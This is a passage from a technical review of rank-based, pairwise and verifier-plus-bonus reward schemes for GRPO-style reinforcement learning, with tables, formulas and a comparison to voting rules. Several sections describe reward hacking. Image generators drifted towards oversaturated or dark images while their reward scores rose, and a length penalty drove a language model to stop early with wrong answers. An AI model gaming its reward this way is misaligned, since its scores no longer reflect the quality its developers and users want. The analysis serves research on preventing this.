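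Choi and colleagues also argue that GOPO is more robust with large groups, because its advantages never exceed 2 while GRPO's gradient tends to grow with the group. But their proof gives only a loose upper bound for GRPO, based on the largest advantage in the group. GRPO's squared advantages average one, so their absolute values average at most one. If each rollout's contribution to the gradient has length at most C, as the proof assumes, GRPO's gradient can't be longer than C for any group size, whereas the bound they prove for GOPO is 2C. Ranks limit the influence of a single outlier in a large group, but the theorem doesn't show that they make the overall update smaller or more stable.

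### How standardisation inflates small differences

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *PREF-GRPO* that amplifying small differences, as Choi and colleagues want to do, ruins image generators.

The Pref-GRPO paper reports that training FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with GRPO led to reward hacking, in which the score rises while the images get worse. With the reward model HPS, the colours became oversaturated from about step 160, yet the score kept climbing. The final model also followed prompts less accurately than it had before GRPO training, scoring 58.8 instead of 61.3 on the paper's own benchmark. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images became dark.

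Wang and colleagues trace this to "illusory advantage". Reward models often give nearly identical scores to images generated from the same prompt, and standardisation magnifies the tiny differences, as it does with a judge's pointwise scores. HPS produced the closest scores of the reward models they examined and led to hacking sooner than UnifiedReward. This fits their explanation, but it is weak evidence because it compares only two reward models, which also differ in which kinds of images they score highly.

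To see how serious the inflation can be, suppose an image's score is its true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that quality and error are both normally distributed. For large groups, the advantages correlate with true quality as follows.

| Spread of true quality within the group | Correlation using scores | Correlation using linear ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
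| 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

GRPO's advantages have the same overall size in all three rows, so the policy receives a full-strength update even in the last row, where about 94% of the advantages' variance is error.

A consistent bias is worse than random error because it doesn't average out over many prompts. If a reward model scores dark images slightly too high, that bias may account for most of the score difference between images of nearly equal quality. Standardisation then magnifies the difference, which trains the image generator strongly towards dark images.

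As the last column shows, ranking doesn't solve this. Pref-GRPO has a judge compare every pair of images and uses each image's win rate as its reward. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the advantages more stable by increasing the variance of the rewards, since good images move towards 1 and bad ones towards 0. The variance does increase, but their method then standardises the win rates. Eight images in strict order therefore get advantages from 1.53 to −1.53, whether their scores differed by 0.3 or 0.0003.

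Small differences would stay small if the judge could declare ties, or if the developer left out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Wang and colleagues reject shrinking the advantages or enlarging the standard deviation because they say this just slows learning. That is a fair objection to shrinking every advantage equally, but leaving out the division would give small updates to groups with small differences and large updates to groups with large ones.

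Ranking still limits the effect of outliers. If one image scored far above seven others because it was unusually dark, standardised ranks would cut its advantage from 2.65 to 1.53. This would slow the model's drift towards darker images, even if no one had identified darkness as the cause of the high score.

### The same scores as win rates

Pref-GRPO replaces the reward model with a pairwise judge and replaces scores with win rates. Wang and colleagues also ran a control that makes only the second change. They kept the UnifiedReward scores, compared the scores of each pair of images to find a winner, and trained on the resulting win rates. They standardised both kinds of reward, which put the updates on the same scale, so this control avoids the main problem with the GOPO comparison.

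The Pref-GRPO paper tested its policies on two benchmarks that measure how well an image matches its prompt. UniGenBench, which the paper introduced, has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check each requirement in four images per prompt. GenEval checks features such as the number, colour and position of objects.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Average UnifiedReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
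| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 |
| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 |

Converting the scores into win rates added 0.70 points on UniGenBench and 0.85 on GenEval. These gains are 12% and 26% of the full method's lead over training on scores, and the rest of the lead came from changing the judge.

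Wang and colleagues also report that the conversion "notably alleviated" the drift towards dark images. This is probably the best evidence that ranks limit reward hacking, since the win rates contained only information already in the scores. However, the evidence consists of sample images. Measuring the average brightness of each policy's output would have been easy and much more convincing.

The benchmark gains are small enough to be chance. If the difference between two policies' scores on a prompt had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error over 600 prompts would be about 0.8 points, which is more than the improvement on UniGenBench. The win-rate policy did better on all six measures, including three other image-quality scores, but all six come from the same pair of training runs, and another run could have moved them all together.

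The policy trained on win rates earned a higher UnifiedReward score (3.20) than the one trained to maximise that score (3.14), which complicates the explanation based on hacking. If win rates helped only by preventing the policy from exploiting the reward model, they should have lowered its score from that model. Ranks may instead have given a better training signal in general, or this run may have gone well by chance.

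The larger gain from the pairwise judge may partly reflect the choice of judge, not just the switch from scoring images to comparing them. The judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is a different model that reasons before giving a verdict. Compared with training on UnifiedReward scores, the largest improvements were in rendering text, from 34.4 to 47.1, and in prompts that require logical reasoning, from 32.1 to 44.1. A judge that reasons could plausibly detect misspelt words or missed implications that the pointwise model doesn't. Converting a reward model's scores differently can't add this information if the scores never reflected it.

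### Stretching the scores instead of ranking them

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, published in September 2026, reports an improvement from exaggerating reward magnitudes, which should do harm if magnitudes mislead. Black-box distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher using only the teacher's text. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. A second network, the critic, learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and GRPO uses the critic's scores for the student's answers as rewards.

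The study identifies a reason why such scores bunch together. The critic's Bradley-Terry loss for a student answer with score r, when the teacher's answer scores d, is

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,r-d}\right)$$

This curve is convex, so for a given average score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. The critic is rewarded for separating the student from the teacher, but not for separating one student answer from another. With the existing method, about 8.5% of groups had a spread of less than 15% of the overall spread at that step. In 17% of groups, the advantages of the top two answers differed by no more than 0.1. GOPO would always place them 0.57 apart.

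The researchers made two changes. The first, calibration, adds a penalty that pulls the sorted scores in each group towards a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1. The second is the stretch. It standardises the scores to get z, applies a signed power function,

$$\hat r = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,|z|^{1.5}$$

and standardises the result again. The function preserves the order, pulls moderate scores towards the average and pushes extreme ones away from it. Because of the second standardisation, the stretch changes the shape of the advantages but not their overall size.

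For the bell-curve group in the first table, the stretch raises the best answer's advantage from 1.64 to 1.79 and lowers the fourth-best's from 0.18 to 0.06. Linear ranks move them the opposite way, to 1.53 and 0.22. Both changes are small, and the stretched advantages correlate at 0.99 with the originals.

The ablation tested each change with and without the other on 479 user requests. A judge model compared the student's answer with a reference answer, and a score of 50 means the two were about equally good.

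| Changes | 3B, one epoch | 3B, two epochs | 1.5B, one epoch | 1.5B, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48.44 | 48.52 | 46.05 | 46.37 |
| Stretch only | 48.88 | 48.95 | 46.44 | 46.69 |
| Calibration only | 47.52 | 49.60 | 46.40 | 47.38 |
| Both | 50.19 | 50.27 | 47.36 | 47.70 |

The stretch alone added 0.3 to 0.4 points in all four columns. With a calibrated critic, it added 2.67 points for the larger student and 0.96 for the smaller one after one epoch, but only 0.67 and 0.32 after two. Most of its benefit therefore seems to be faster learning rather than a better final policy.

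*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* also tested other transformations in place of the stretch. With the smaller student and a calibrated critic, the score was 46.40 with no transformation, 46.44 when only the winner's reward was boosted, 46.69 with ranks and 47.36 with the stretch. The paper cites GOPO for the rank version, but assigns each rank a value from the normal distribution and then standardises the values. Its rank version therefore lacks GOPO's larger updates and comes close to the control that Choi and colleagues left out, though on another task. It scored 0.29 points higher than no transformation.

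That doesn't settle whether score magnitudes are useful, because calibration had already removed some of the information in them. If the critic satisfied the penalty perfectly, each score would depend only on the answer's rank and the group's average. Ranking would discard nothing, and the stretch would be a rank-to-reward mapping, slightly heavier at both ends than a bell curve. The penalty had a small weight, so the real critic was only partly calibrated. Comparing ranks with stretched scores from an uncalibrated critic would have been more informative.

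The results for different exponents are also puzzling. An exponent of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, and larger ones stretch them more.

| Exponent | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B student | 47.52 | 50.20 | 50.15 | 50.19 | 50.14 | 49.72 |
| 1.5B student | 46.40 | 47.29 | 47.34 | 47.36 | 47.30 | 47.02 |

Almost all of the gain appears when the exponent rises from 1.0 to 1.2, although this barely changes the advantages. For a group with a bell-curve distribution, the advantages before and after have a correlation of 0.998. Raising the exponent to 1.6 changes them considerably more but has no effect on the score. If the shape of the advantages were responsible for the gain, the gain should grow more gradually.

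The four runs with exponents from 1.2 to 1.6 agree to within 0.07 points for each student, which suggests that chance had little to do with the unstretched runs' lower scores. The unstretched runs may have differed in some other way. The study's error bars don't show how much scores vary between training runs, because the researchers repeated only the judging, with five random seeds. A few more runs with an exponent of 1 would show whether the stretch caused the gain.

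## RLRR and Behavioral Self-Rewarding: adding rank rewards to a pass-or-fail check

A verifier's verdict is usually more reliable than a reward model's score, so developers who have a verifier will want to keep its verdict rather than replace it with a rank. But GRPO learns nothing from the verdict when all the rollouts in a group pass or all fail. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *From Absolute to Relative* that such groups become the majority as training proceeds. In the later stages of one run, fewer than 40% of prompts still produced a mixture of passes and failures.

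When all the rollouts in a group pass or all fail, a rank bonus can still separate them. The reward then combines the pass-or-fail score with the bonus, so the size of the bonus can matter as well as how it varies with rank.

### RLRR's two formulas

Niu and colleagues published Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR) in January 2026. They trained a model that ranks four answers at a time, so a group of eight needs two passes. A sorting rule then merges the results, placing all correct answers above incorrect ones. It groups the correct answers by length into bins 2,048 tokens wide, puts the bins with shorter answers first, and uses the ranking model's order only within each bin.

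For tasks with a verifier, the hybrid formula adds a bonus to the pass-or-fail mark:

$$\text{reward} = \text{mark} + \tau \tanh\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r}-1\right)$$

Here r is the answer's rank, r_max is the lowest rank in the group, and τ, normally 0.1, sets the size of the bonus. The tanh function is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1.

For tasks without a verifier, the reward follows the linear scheme, (r_max − r)/(r_max − 1). Niu and colleagues also tried this reward on tasks with a verifier. There, the verifier's verdict affects the reward only through the ranking, because the sorting rule puts correct answers first.

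The table gives the hybrid bonus for eight ranks and the advantages that follow if GRPO standardises the rewards.

| Rank | Bonus divided by τ | Hybrid advantage, unanimous group | Hybrid advantage, four passes | Linear advantage, any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
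| 5 | 0.54 | −0.13 | −0.95 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 0.32 | −0.71 | −0.99 | −0.65 |
| 7 | 0.14 | −1.20 | −1.02 | −1.09 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −1.58 | −1.05 | −1.53 |

The function strongly boosts top-ranked answers, as Niu and colleagues write, but it boosts the top three almost equally. The expression inside the tanh is 7 for first place and 3 for second, and tanh is nearly flat at both values. The bonus is built on a reciprocal, but it does the opposite of the plain reciprocal scheme, which gives first place a large lead and barely separates the lower ranks. In a unanimous group, the hybrid advantages correlate at 0.98 with the linear ones and only 0.72 with the plain reciprocal ones.

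The formula also depends only on the ratio of r to r_max. Fourth place out of eight earns the same bonus as eighth out of sixteen, so the mapping keeps its shape as the group grows, as the quantile-based weights in evolution strategies do.

### Where the size of the bonus matters

When every response in a group gets the same pass-or-fail mark, standardisation cancels both that mark and τ, so setting τ to 0.001 has the same effect as setting it to 0.1.

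Wang (2026) proved this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* for a bonus that isn't based on ranks. An agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation earned a small extra reward for predicting what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed and the bonus accounted for most of the variation in reward, the coefficient on the bonus cancelled out of the advantages. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about the same size each time, and each time the agent became good at predicting its observations but almost completely stopped finishing its tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the agent back to the level of one trained without the bonus.

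Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with a penalty of up to 0.3 for long answers. When every answer in a group was wrong, the shortest got the highest reward. With standardisation, the advantages in such a group ran from about −1.4 to 1.4, as large as in a mixed group of right and wrong answers. Without dividing by the standard deviation, they ran from −0.12 to 0.12, compared with −0.7 to 0.7 in a mixed group. Over four runs, standardised training cut accuracy from about 72% to an average of 8%, and the answers shrank to a few tokens. In the one run without the division, accuracy stayed at 72%.

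The danger of a small bonus depends on what it rewards. When Yu reversed the penalty so that the longest wrong answer did best, or rewarded wrong answers for correct formatting, accuracy didn't collapse within the 40 steps tested. The damage came from a bonus that the policy could earn by stopping early with a wrong answer. RLRR avoids this problem because it prefers short answers only when they are correct.

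τ does matter in mixed groups. With four passes and four failures, the standard deviation of the hybrid rewards is 0.53, compared with 0.037 in a unanimous group, so the same bonus changes the advantages about one-fourteenth as much. The best and worst passes get nearly equal advantages, 1.01 and 0.97. At its default setting, the hybrid version therefore behaves like an ordinary verifier in mixed groups and like a ranking in unanimous ones.

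### Hybrid against linear

Niu and colleagues trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks and two kinds of logic puzzle. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which all the answers pass or all fail.

| Training | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, logic | 8B, mathematics | 8B, logic |
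|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.3 | 7.4 | 61.6 | 32.4 |
| GRPO, verifier only | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| DAPO, verifier only | 54.0 | 17.6 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| RLRR, linear | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
| RLRR, hybrid | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |

The two versions tie on mathematics for the smaller model. The hybrid version leads by 1.8 to 6.0 points in the other three columns, each more than the 1.48-point spread in the four-way test by Jia and colleagues.

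Niu and colleagues attribute the linear version's lower scores to the lack of the verifier's mark in its reward. The hybrid version keeps that mark, so its lead should not be credited to the tanh curve. The table of advantages supports this explanation. In groups where all rollouts pass or all fail, the curve determines the update, and the two versions give nearly the same advantages. The differences appear in mixed groups, where the linear reward doesn't account for the gap between passing and failing. If seven rollouts pass and one fails, the linear version gives the fifth-, sixth- and seventh-best correct answers negative advantages, down to −1.09, while the hybrid version gives all seven a positive advantage.

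Isolating the effect of the mapping would require a third version that adds a linear bonus to the pass-or-fail mark. With τ at 0.1 and four of eight responses passing, its advantages would correlate above 0.999 with the hybrid ones, so the experiment would probably find no difference. A plain reciprocal bonus would be more informative, because it would considerably change the updates in groups where all responses pass or all fail.

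### Large bonuses and clipped advantages

In RLRR, every pass earns more than every failure however large τ is, because the sorting rule ranks passes above failures and so gives them larger bonuses. Niu and colleagues still found that performance fell when τ was too large, because the bonus outweighed the pass-or-fail mark. With seven passes and one failure, for example, the lowest-ranked pass gets a negative advantage once τ exceeds about 0.28, so training discourages a correct answer.

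Their remedy is to clip the advantages after computing them. A correct answer's advantage can't fall below −0.001, and an incorrect answer's can't rise above 0.001. They report that this largely prevents the harm from a large τ. (This clipping is separate from the clipping of probability ratios that GRPO already uses.)

At the default τ of 0.1 and a group size of eight, the limits affect the hybrid version only when all the rollouts pass or all fail. If all eight pass, the top four keep their positive advantages and the bottom four get almost zero. If all eight fail, the bottom four keep their negative advantages and the top four get almost zero. As a result, the advantages average 0.45 in the all-pass group and −0.45 in the all-fail group, instead of zero.

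The clipped update therefore favours correct answers even if the ranking is worthless, which could explain the result of a control experiment by Niu and colleagues. The control kept correct answers above incorrect ones but ordered the answers within each category at random. On four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3%, the random ranking 37.5% and the real ranking 38.0%. About 70% of the improvement over GRPO thus came without any information about which correct answer was better. They take this as evidence that putting correctness first provides a stable foundation and that the ranking model improves on it.

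Plain GRPO already rewards correct answers over incorrect ones, though, so putting correctness first doesn't explain why random ranking helped. Clipping might explain it, if the random-ranking control kept the clipping. Random advantages that average zero would cancel out over many prompts, while clipped advantages would keep pushing the policy towards passing. But another experiment in the paper counts against this explanation. Replacing the group average in GRPO with a fixed baseline of 0.5, which also encourages every pass and discourages every failure, reduced performance and made training unstable. The difference of about one point may instead be noise.

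RLRR beat GRPO by 0.4 points with groups of four and by 1.0 with groups of eight, but the two tied at 55.4% with groups of sixteen. Niu and colleagues explain the tie by noting that the answers in a large group are less likely to all pass or all fail, so GRPO wastes fewer groups. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning RLRR's lead should have been largest with groups of four.

### Writing, where no verifier exists

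Niu and colleagues tested ranking more cleanly on open-ended writing by comparing a reward model's scores with the linear ranks derived from them. The policy had 1.7 billion parameters, and a separate critic model graded its writing in six domains.

| Source of the reward | Trained on scores | Trained on ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM reward model | 73.12 | 74.71 |
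| Their ranking model | – | 81.33 |

Converting scores to ranks added 0.76 points with one reward model and 1.59 with the other, and it helped in every domain with both. The domains aren't independent evidence, because all six grades in a comparison come from the same pair of policies, but a gain with two reward models is stronger evidence than a gain with one.

Switching to the ranking model added at least 6.6 points more. As in the Pref-GRPO experiment on images, changing the judge mattered far more than changing how its scores were turned into rewards. Part of the ranking model's lead may come from its training data, which Niu and colleagues built for this task, and not only from seeing several answers together.

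### From comparisons to a bounded reward

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) also adds a rank-based bonus to a verifier's score, but controls the size of the bonus more carefully. Its method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, trains software agents that search a code repository, edit files and run commands to fix a reported bug. The verifier is the repository's test suite. A failed attempt scores 0 whether the agent nearly repaired the faulty file or achieved nothing.

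The policy acts as its own judge. For each bug it makes eight attempts, and the method turns them into rewards as follows.

1. Separate the passes from the failures. The judge compares only attempts with the same outcome, and in the main version it compares only failures.
2. Show the judge two attempts at a time, along with a known correct fix that the agent itself never sees. The judge reads the actions and their results, without the agent's private reasoning. It picks a winner and labels its preference slight, clear or strong. Eight failures take 20 comparisons instead of all 28.
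3. Fit a Bradley-Terry score to each attempt, counting a clear preference twice and a strong one three times.
4. Standardise the scores within the failures. Call the result z.
5. Apply a dead zone, which sets scores near the average to zero, and flatten the extremes with a tanh curve:

$$u = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,\tanh\left(\frac{\max(|z|-0.5,\ 0)}{0.5}\right)$$

6. Centre the scores that lie outside the dead zone, rescale them so that the largest is 1 or −1, and multiply by 0.15. The result is the bonus.

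The dead zone limits the harm when the judge swaps two attempts near the middle of the ranking, because both get a bonus of zero. But real differences between attempts in the middle don't affect the bonus either.

The dead zone doesn't help when all the differences in a group are tiny, because standardisation in step 4 comes first and enlarges them. With only two failures, z is always 0.71 and −0.71, both outside the dead zone. The final rescaling then raises the bonuses to the full 0.15 and −0.15, so a slight preference has the same effect as a strong one.

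Conversely, a failure that scores well above the rest can earn no bonus. Suppose the other seven failures are exactly level. Each has a z of −0.35 and falls in the dead zone. Only the top score is left, and centring a single number gives zero, so no attempt earns a bonus. This is an odd property for a method meant to find the best failure, though exact ties should be rare because the judge has to choose a winner every time.

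### A limit that protects the verdict

If the bonus for a failure is at most a₀ and the bonus for a pass is at least −a₁, the best possible failure earns a₀ and the worst possible pass earns 1 − a₁. Every pass therefore earns more than every failure as long as

$$a_0 + a_1 < 1$$

Wu and colleagues set a₀ to 0.15 and a₁ to 0 in the main version, which leaves a gap of at least 0.85. Jia and colleagues apply their bonus only to passes, and it is at least −0.5, so their method also meets the condition. RLRR doesn't need such a limit because it builds correctness into the ranking.

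The condition preserves the order of the rewards, but an update depends on how each reward compares with the group average. Suppose one attempt passes and seven fail. The average reward is 0.125, since the failures' bonuses add up to zero. The best failure receives 0.15, so its advantage is slightly positive and training makes it a little more likely. That may be desirable if the attempt nearly succeeded, but a developer who never wants to encourage a failure needs another safeguard, such as RLRR's clipping.

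Wu and colleagues calculate each attempt's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other seven, without dividing by the standard deviation. When all eight fail, the best failure's advantage is therefore at most 0.17, compared with 0.57 for each pass in a group with four passes. Halving the bonus halves its influence in an all-fail group. If GRPO standardised the same rewards, the best failure's advantage would be about 1.5, assuming evenly spaced scores.

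### The mapping test

Wu and colleagues tested simpler versions of step 5 on a 14-billion-parameter policy. If removing the softness means leaving out the tanh, and the eight failures have evenly spaced scores, the top half get the bonuses below and the bottom half get the same bonuses with a minus sign.

| Rank | No dead zone, no softness | Dead zone, no softness | Dead zone and softness |
|---|---|---|---|
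| 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |

The first version is the linear scheme. Every pair of versions correlates at 0.96 or higher, so the mappings in this test are much more alike than the linear and plain reciprocal schemes are.

The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and other issues from software projects. Each policy attempted every issue three times, and Pass@3 is the share it solved at least once.

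| Training reward | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 31.0 | 45.0 |
| No dead zone, no softness | 32.0 | 45.6 |
| Dead zone, no softness | 32.6 | 44.0 |
| Dead zone and softness | 33.2 | 46.6 |

The linear version gained 1.0 point of accuracy and the full version 2.2, so the mapping accounts for more than half of the method's gain if the difference is real. But evaluation noise alone could produce most of the 1.2-point spread among the three accuracies. When Wu and colleagues repeated the evaluation of a 14-billion-parameter policy, its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of between 0.5 and 1.4 points. With a typical value of 1.05, the average of three evaluations has a standard error of about 0.6, so three equally good policies would differ by about 1.0 point from best to worst. Differences between training runs would add to this.

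The versions don't rank in the same order on Pass@3 either. The dead zone on its own raised accuracy but lowered Pass@3 compared with the verifier alone. This experiment is too small to show what effect, if any, the mapping has.

The evidence for the method as a whole is stronger. The full version beat the verifier alone by 2.2 points after 270 training steps and by 2.6 after 400, with standard errors of about 0.9. A 32-billion-parameter policy gained 1.1 points. Accuracy also rose on two other benchmarks in all three settings. Judging lengthened training by about 20%, but the extra time doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the policy with the bonus did better after 270 steps (33.2%) than the policy without it did after 400 (32.1%).

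### Random rewards as a control

An improvement after adding a reward doesn't prove that the reward contained useful information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that training with random rewards raised one Qwen mathematics model's score on a standard benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The effect mostly did not carry over to other model families. A plausible reason is that training brought out skills this model already had.

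Wu and colleagues also used Qwen models, so they needed to rule this out. They gave the 14-billion-parameter policy random bonuses in the same range as the real ones. It reached 30.9% accuracy and 42.8% on Pass@3, compared with 31.0% and 45.0% with the verifier alone. With the real bonuses, it reached 33.2% and 46.6%. The judge's comparisons therefore seem to contain useful information, and breaking ties between failures isn't enough alone.

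A random ranking helped RLRR, but random bonuses didn't help Behavioral Self-Rewarding, possibly because the two methods treat advantages differently. Without RLRR's clipping, random bonuses encourage failures as often as they discourage them, so they add noise but no consistent direction.

The judge was useful, though far from perfect. Wu and colleagues checked samples of its verdicts against those of a stronger model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect and random choices would score about 0.5. It declined somewhat toward the end of training.

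### Which rollouts to rank

Wu and colleagues also compared giving rank bonuses to failures only, passes only, and both. Ranking only the failures gave the 33.2% above and a Pass@3 of 46.6%. Ranking both gave 33.1%, with a Pass@3 of 44.6%, and ranking only the passes gave 32.0%, with a Pass@3 of 44.0%.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found something similar using a reward model's scores instead of ranks. Their method, HERO, rescales the scores of passes to a narrow band around 1 and those of failures to a narrow band around 0. Distinguishing only among failures raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on mathematics problems with easily checked answers, and from 62.2% to 68.4% on problems with hard-to-check answers. In this test, the policy trained only on problems with easily checked answers, so the larger gain came on a kind of problem it hadn't trained on.

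A band of 0.05 on either side worked best when the verifier was reliable, while 0.1 or 0.2 worked better on a mixture that included problems it often misjudged. Rank rewards should therefore have more influence when the verifier is less reliable.

Jia and colleagues rank only the passes. They wanted to improve the reasoning behind correct answers, and ranking failures wouldn't do that directly. SWE-bench Verified measures only whether the tests pass, so it can't show whether a bonus for passes led to cleaner fixes.

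### Joint ranking and separate grades

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe two alternatives to pairwise comparison. In the first, the judge considers all attempts with the same outcome together and grades each from 1 to 5, with ties allowed. This is close to the groupwise judging of Jia and colleagues. In the second, the judge grades each attempt alone against a checklist, and the method subtracts points for unmet criteria and warning signs.

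Neither clearly improved results in preliminary experiments, so Wu and colleagues didn't tune them or report any figures. This is weak evidence that judging a whole group at once isn't always better. A software agent's attempt can run to 40 steps, and eight attempts, even condensed, are a lot for a 14-billion-parameter judge to compare in one pass. The correct solutions that Jia and colleagues ranked were presumably much shorter.

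## Borda and Dowdall voting: when repeated rankings disagree

If a judge always ranks the same four answers in the same order, the top answer gets the highest reward under every mapping that rewards higher ranks more. When rankings vary, as they do between judges and between repeated calls to one judge, training depends on each answer's average reward. The answer with the highest average under one mapping may then have the lowest under another. Elections raise the same problem because they also combine many rankings into one result.

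### Points for places

In positional voting, each voter ranks the candidates, each place earns a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. The best-known version is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda published in 1784. Its points are evenly spaced, for example 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four candidates. Dividing these points by 3 gives the linear rewards, so a candidate's average Borda score divided by 3 is its pairwise win rate.

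The Pacific island state of Nauru has elected its parliament by a different rule since 1971. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, traces the rule to Desmond Dowdall, then the country's Secretary for Justice. A first preference counts as 1, a second as 1/2, a third as 1/3 and so on. The reciprocal scheme rescales these points, which doesn't affect who wins if every ballot ranks all the candidates, as Nauru's law requires. The exponential scheme also has a precedent in the work of Borda's contemporary Laplace, who argued for points that fall geometrically.

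### Four answers, two winners

Suppose four answers are ranked many times. A comes first in 40% of the rankings and last in the other 60%. B always comes second, and C and D share the remaining places equally.

| Answer | First | Second | Third | Last | Linear | Exponential (γ = 1/2) | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
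| C | 30% | 0% | 50% | 20% | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| D | 30% | 0% | 50% | 20% | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

B leads under the linear scheme, but under the reciprocal scheme A leads and B comes last. A always earns either 1 or 0, so its average is 0.40 under every scheme. B always earns the second-place reward, so it beats A whenever that reward is above 0.40. The reward is just above 0.40 under the exponential scheme with γ = 1/2, so B wins there, even though this scheme and the reciprocal one give almost identical advantages within any single ranking. With γ below about 0.46, A would win.

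The same reversal occurs in GRPO. Without ties, the rewards in every group have the same mean and standard deviation, so we can average the advantages directly. Under the linear scheme, B's average advantage is 0.45 and A's is −0.27, so the policy moves towards B and away from A. Under the reciprocal scheme, A's is 0.10 and B's is −0.07, so the policy moves the other way, though more slowly. A policy rarely produces the same four answers twice, but its groups may repeatedly include both a bold answer that divides judges and a safe one that none of them dislikes.

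The linear scheme favours broad acceptability, and the reciprocal scheme favours frequent first places. If two answers have the same average rank, the reciprocal and exponential schemes tend to favour the one whose rank varies more. Reilly calls Nauru's rule "much more majoritarian" than a standard Borda count, because it takes two second preferences or four fourth preferences to match one first preference. But the answer with the most first preferences may not have a majority of them. In the example, A wins under the reciprocal scheme even though it loses to each of the other answers in 60% of rankings. A could never win a Borda count, because an answer that loses every head-to-head vote has a win rate below one half. Win rates average one half across all the answers, so some other answer must score higher.

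### When all mappings agree

Disagreement between rankings doesn't always make the choice of mapping important. If wₖ is the reward for rank k among K answers, an answer's average reward is

$$w_K + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(w_k-w_{k+1})\,P(\text{rank}\le k)$$

None of the differences in brackets is negative, because no mapping gives a higher reward to a lower rank. So if X is at least as likely as Y to come first, to reach the top two, and so on down the ranking, then X's average reward is at least as high as Y's under every mapping. Neither A nor B meets this condition against the other, because A comes first more often but B reaches the top two more often.

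Ordinary noise in a judge's verdicts may therefore be harmless. Suppose the judge perceives each answer's quality plus a random error, drawn independently from the same distribution for every answer. Then the better of two answers is at least as likely as the other to rank first, in the top two, and so on, so every mapping puts their average rewards in the same order. The order can reverse only if verdicts vary more for some answers than for others, as they might when an answer is controversial or hard to check.

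How often this happens in training is unclear. Jia and colleagues' stability test measured only reward variance, which doesn't show whether any two answers would switch order under another mapping.

### Combining several judges

A developer with several rankings of the same group can convert each ranking to rewards and average them, or combine the rankings first and convert once. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), which trains an agent to control robots and toys, combines them first. Several judges rank eight rollouts, with ties allowed. The method converts each judge's ranks to evenly spaced scores, as in a Borda count, and averages each rollout's scores. It then ranks the rollouts again by those averages and gives the new ranks evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0.3.

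In the four-answer example, this procedure would put B first, C and D tied for second, and A last. Replacing the final step with the reciprocal scheme would still leave B first, because the Borda count already put it there. The second ranking also discards the sizes of the gaps between the averages. The averages for C and A are only 0.07 apart, but on a scale from 0 to 1 their new rewards would be 0.5 apart.

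Judges use numerical scales differently, which is one reason to combine their ranks rather than their scores. In *EvoLM* (2026), averaging the raw scores of five language-model judges destroyed the order of the answers. However, the policy trained with one judge scored 69.3%, higher than the policies trained with five, which scored between 66.2% and 67.7% depending on how the judges' verdicts were combined.

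### What comparisons alone can determine

An answer's rank is one plus the number of rivals above it. Its average rank over many rankings is therefore

$$\text{average rank of } i = 1+\sum_{j\ne i}P(j \text{ beats } i)$$

Linear rewards fall by the same amount with each rank, so their average depends only on the average rank, which can be calculated from the pairwise results alone.

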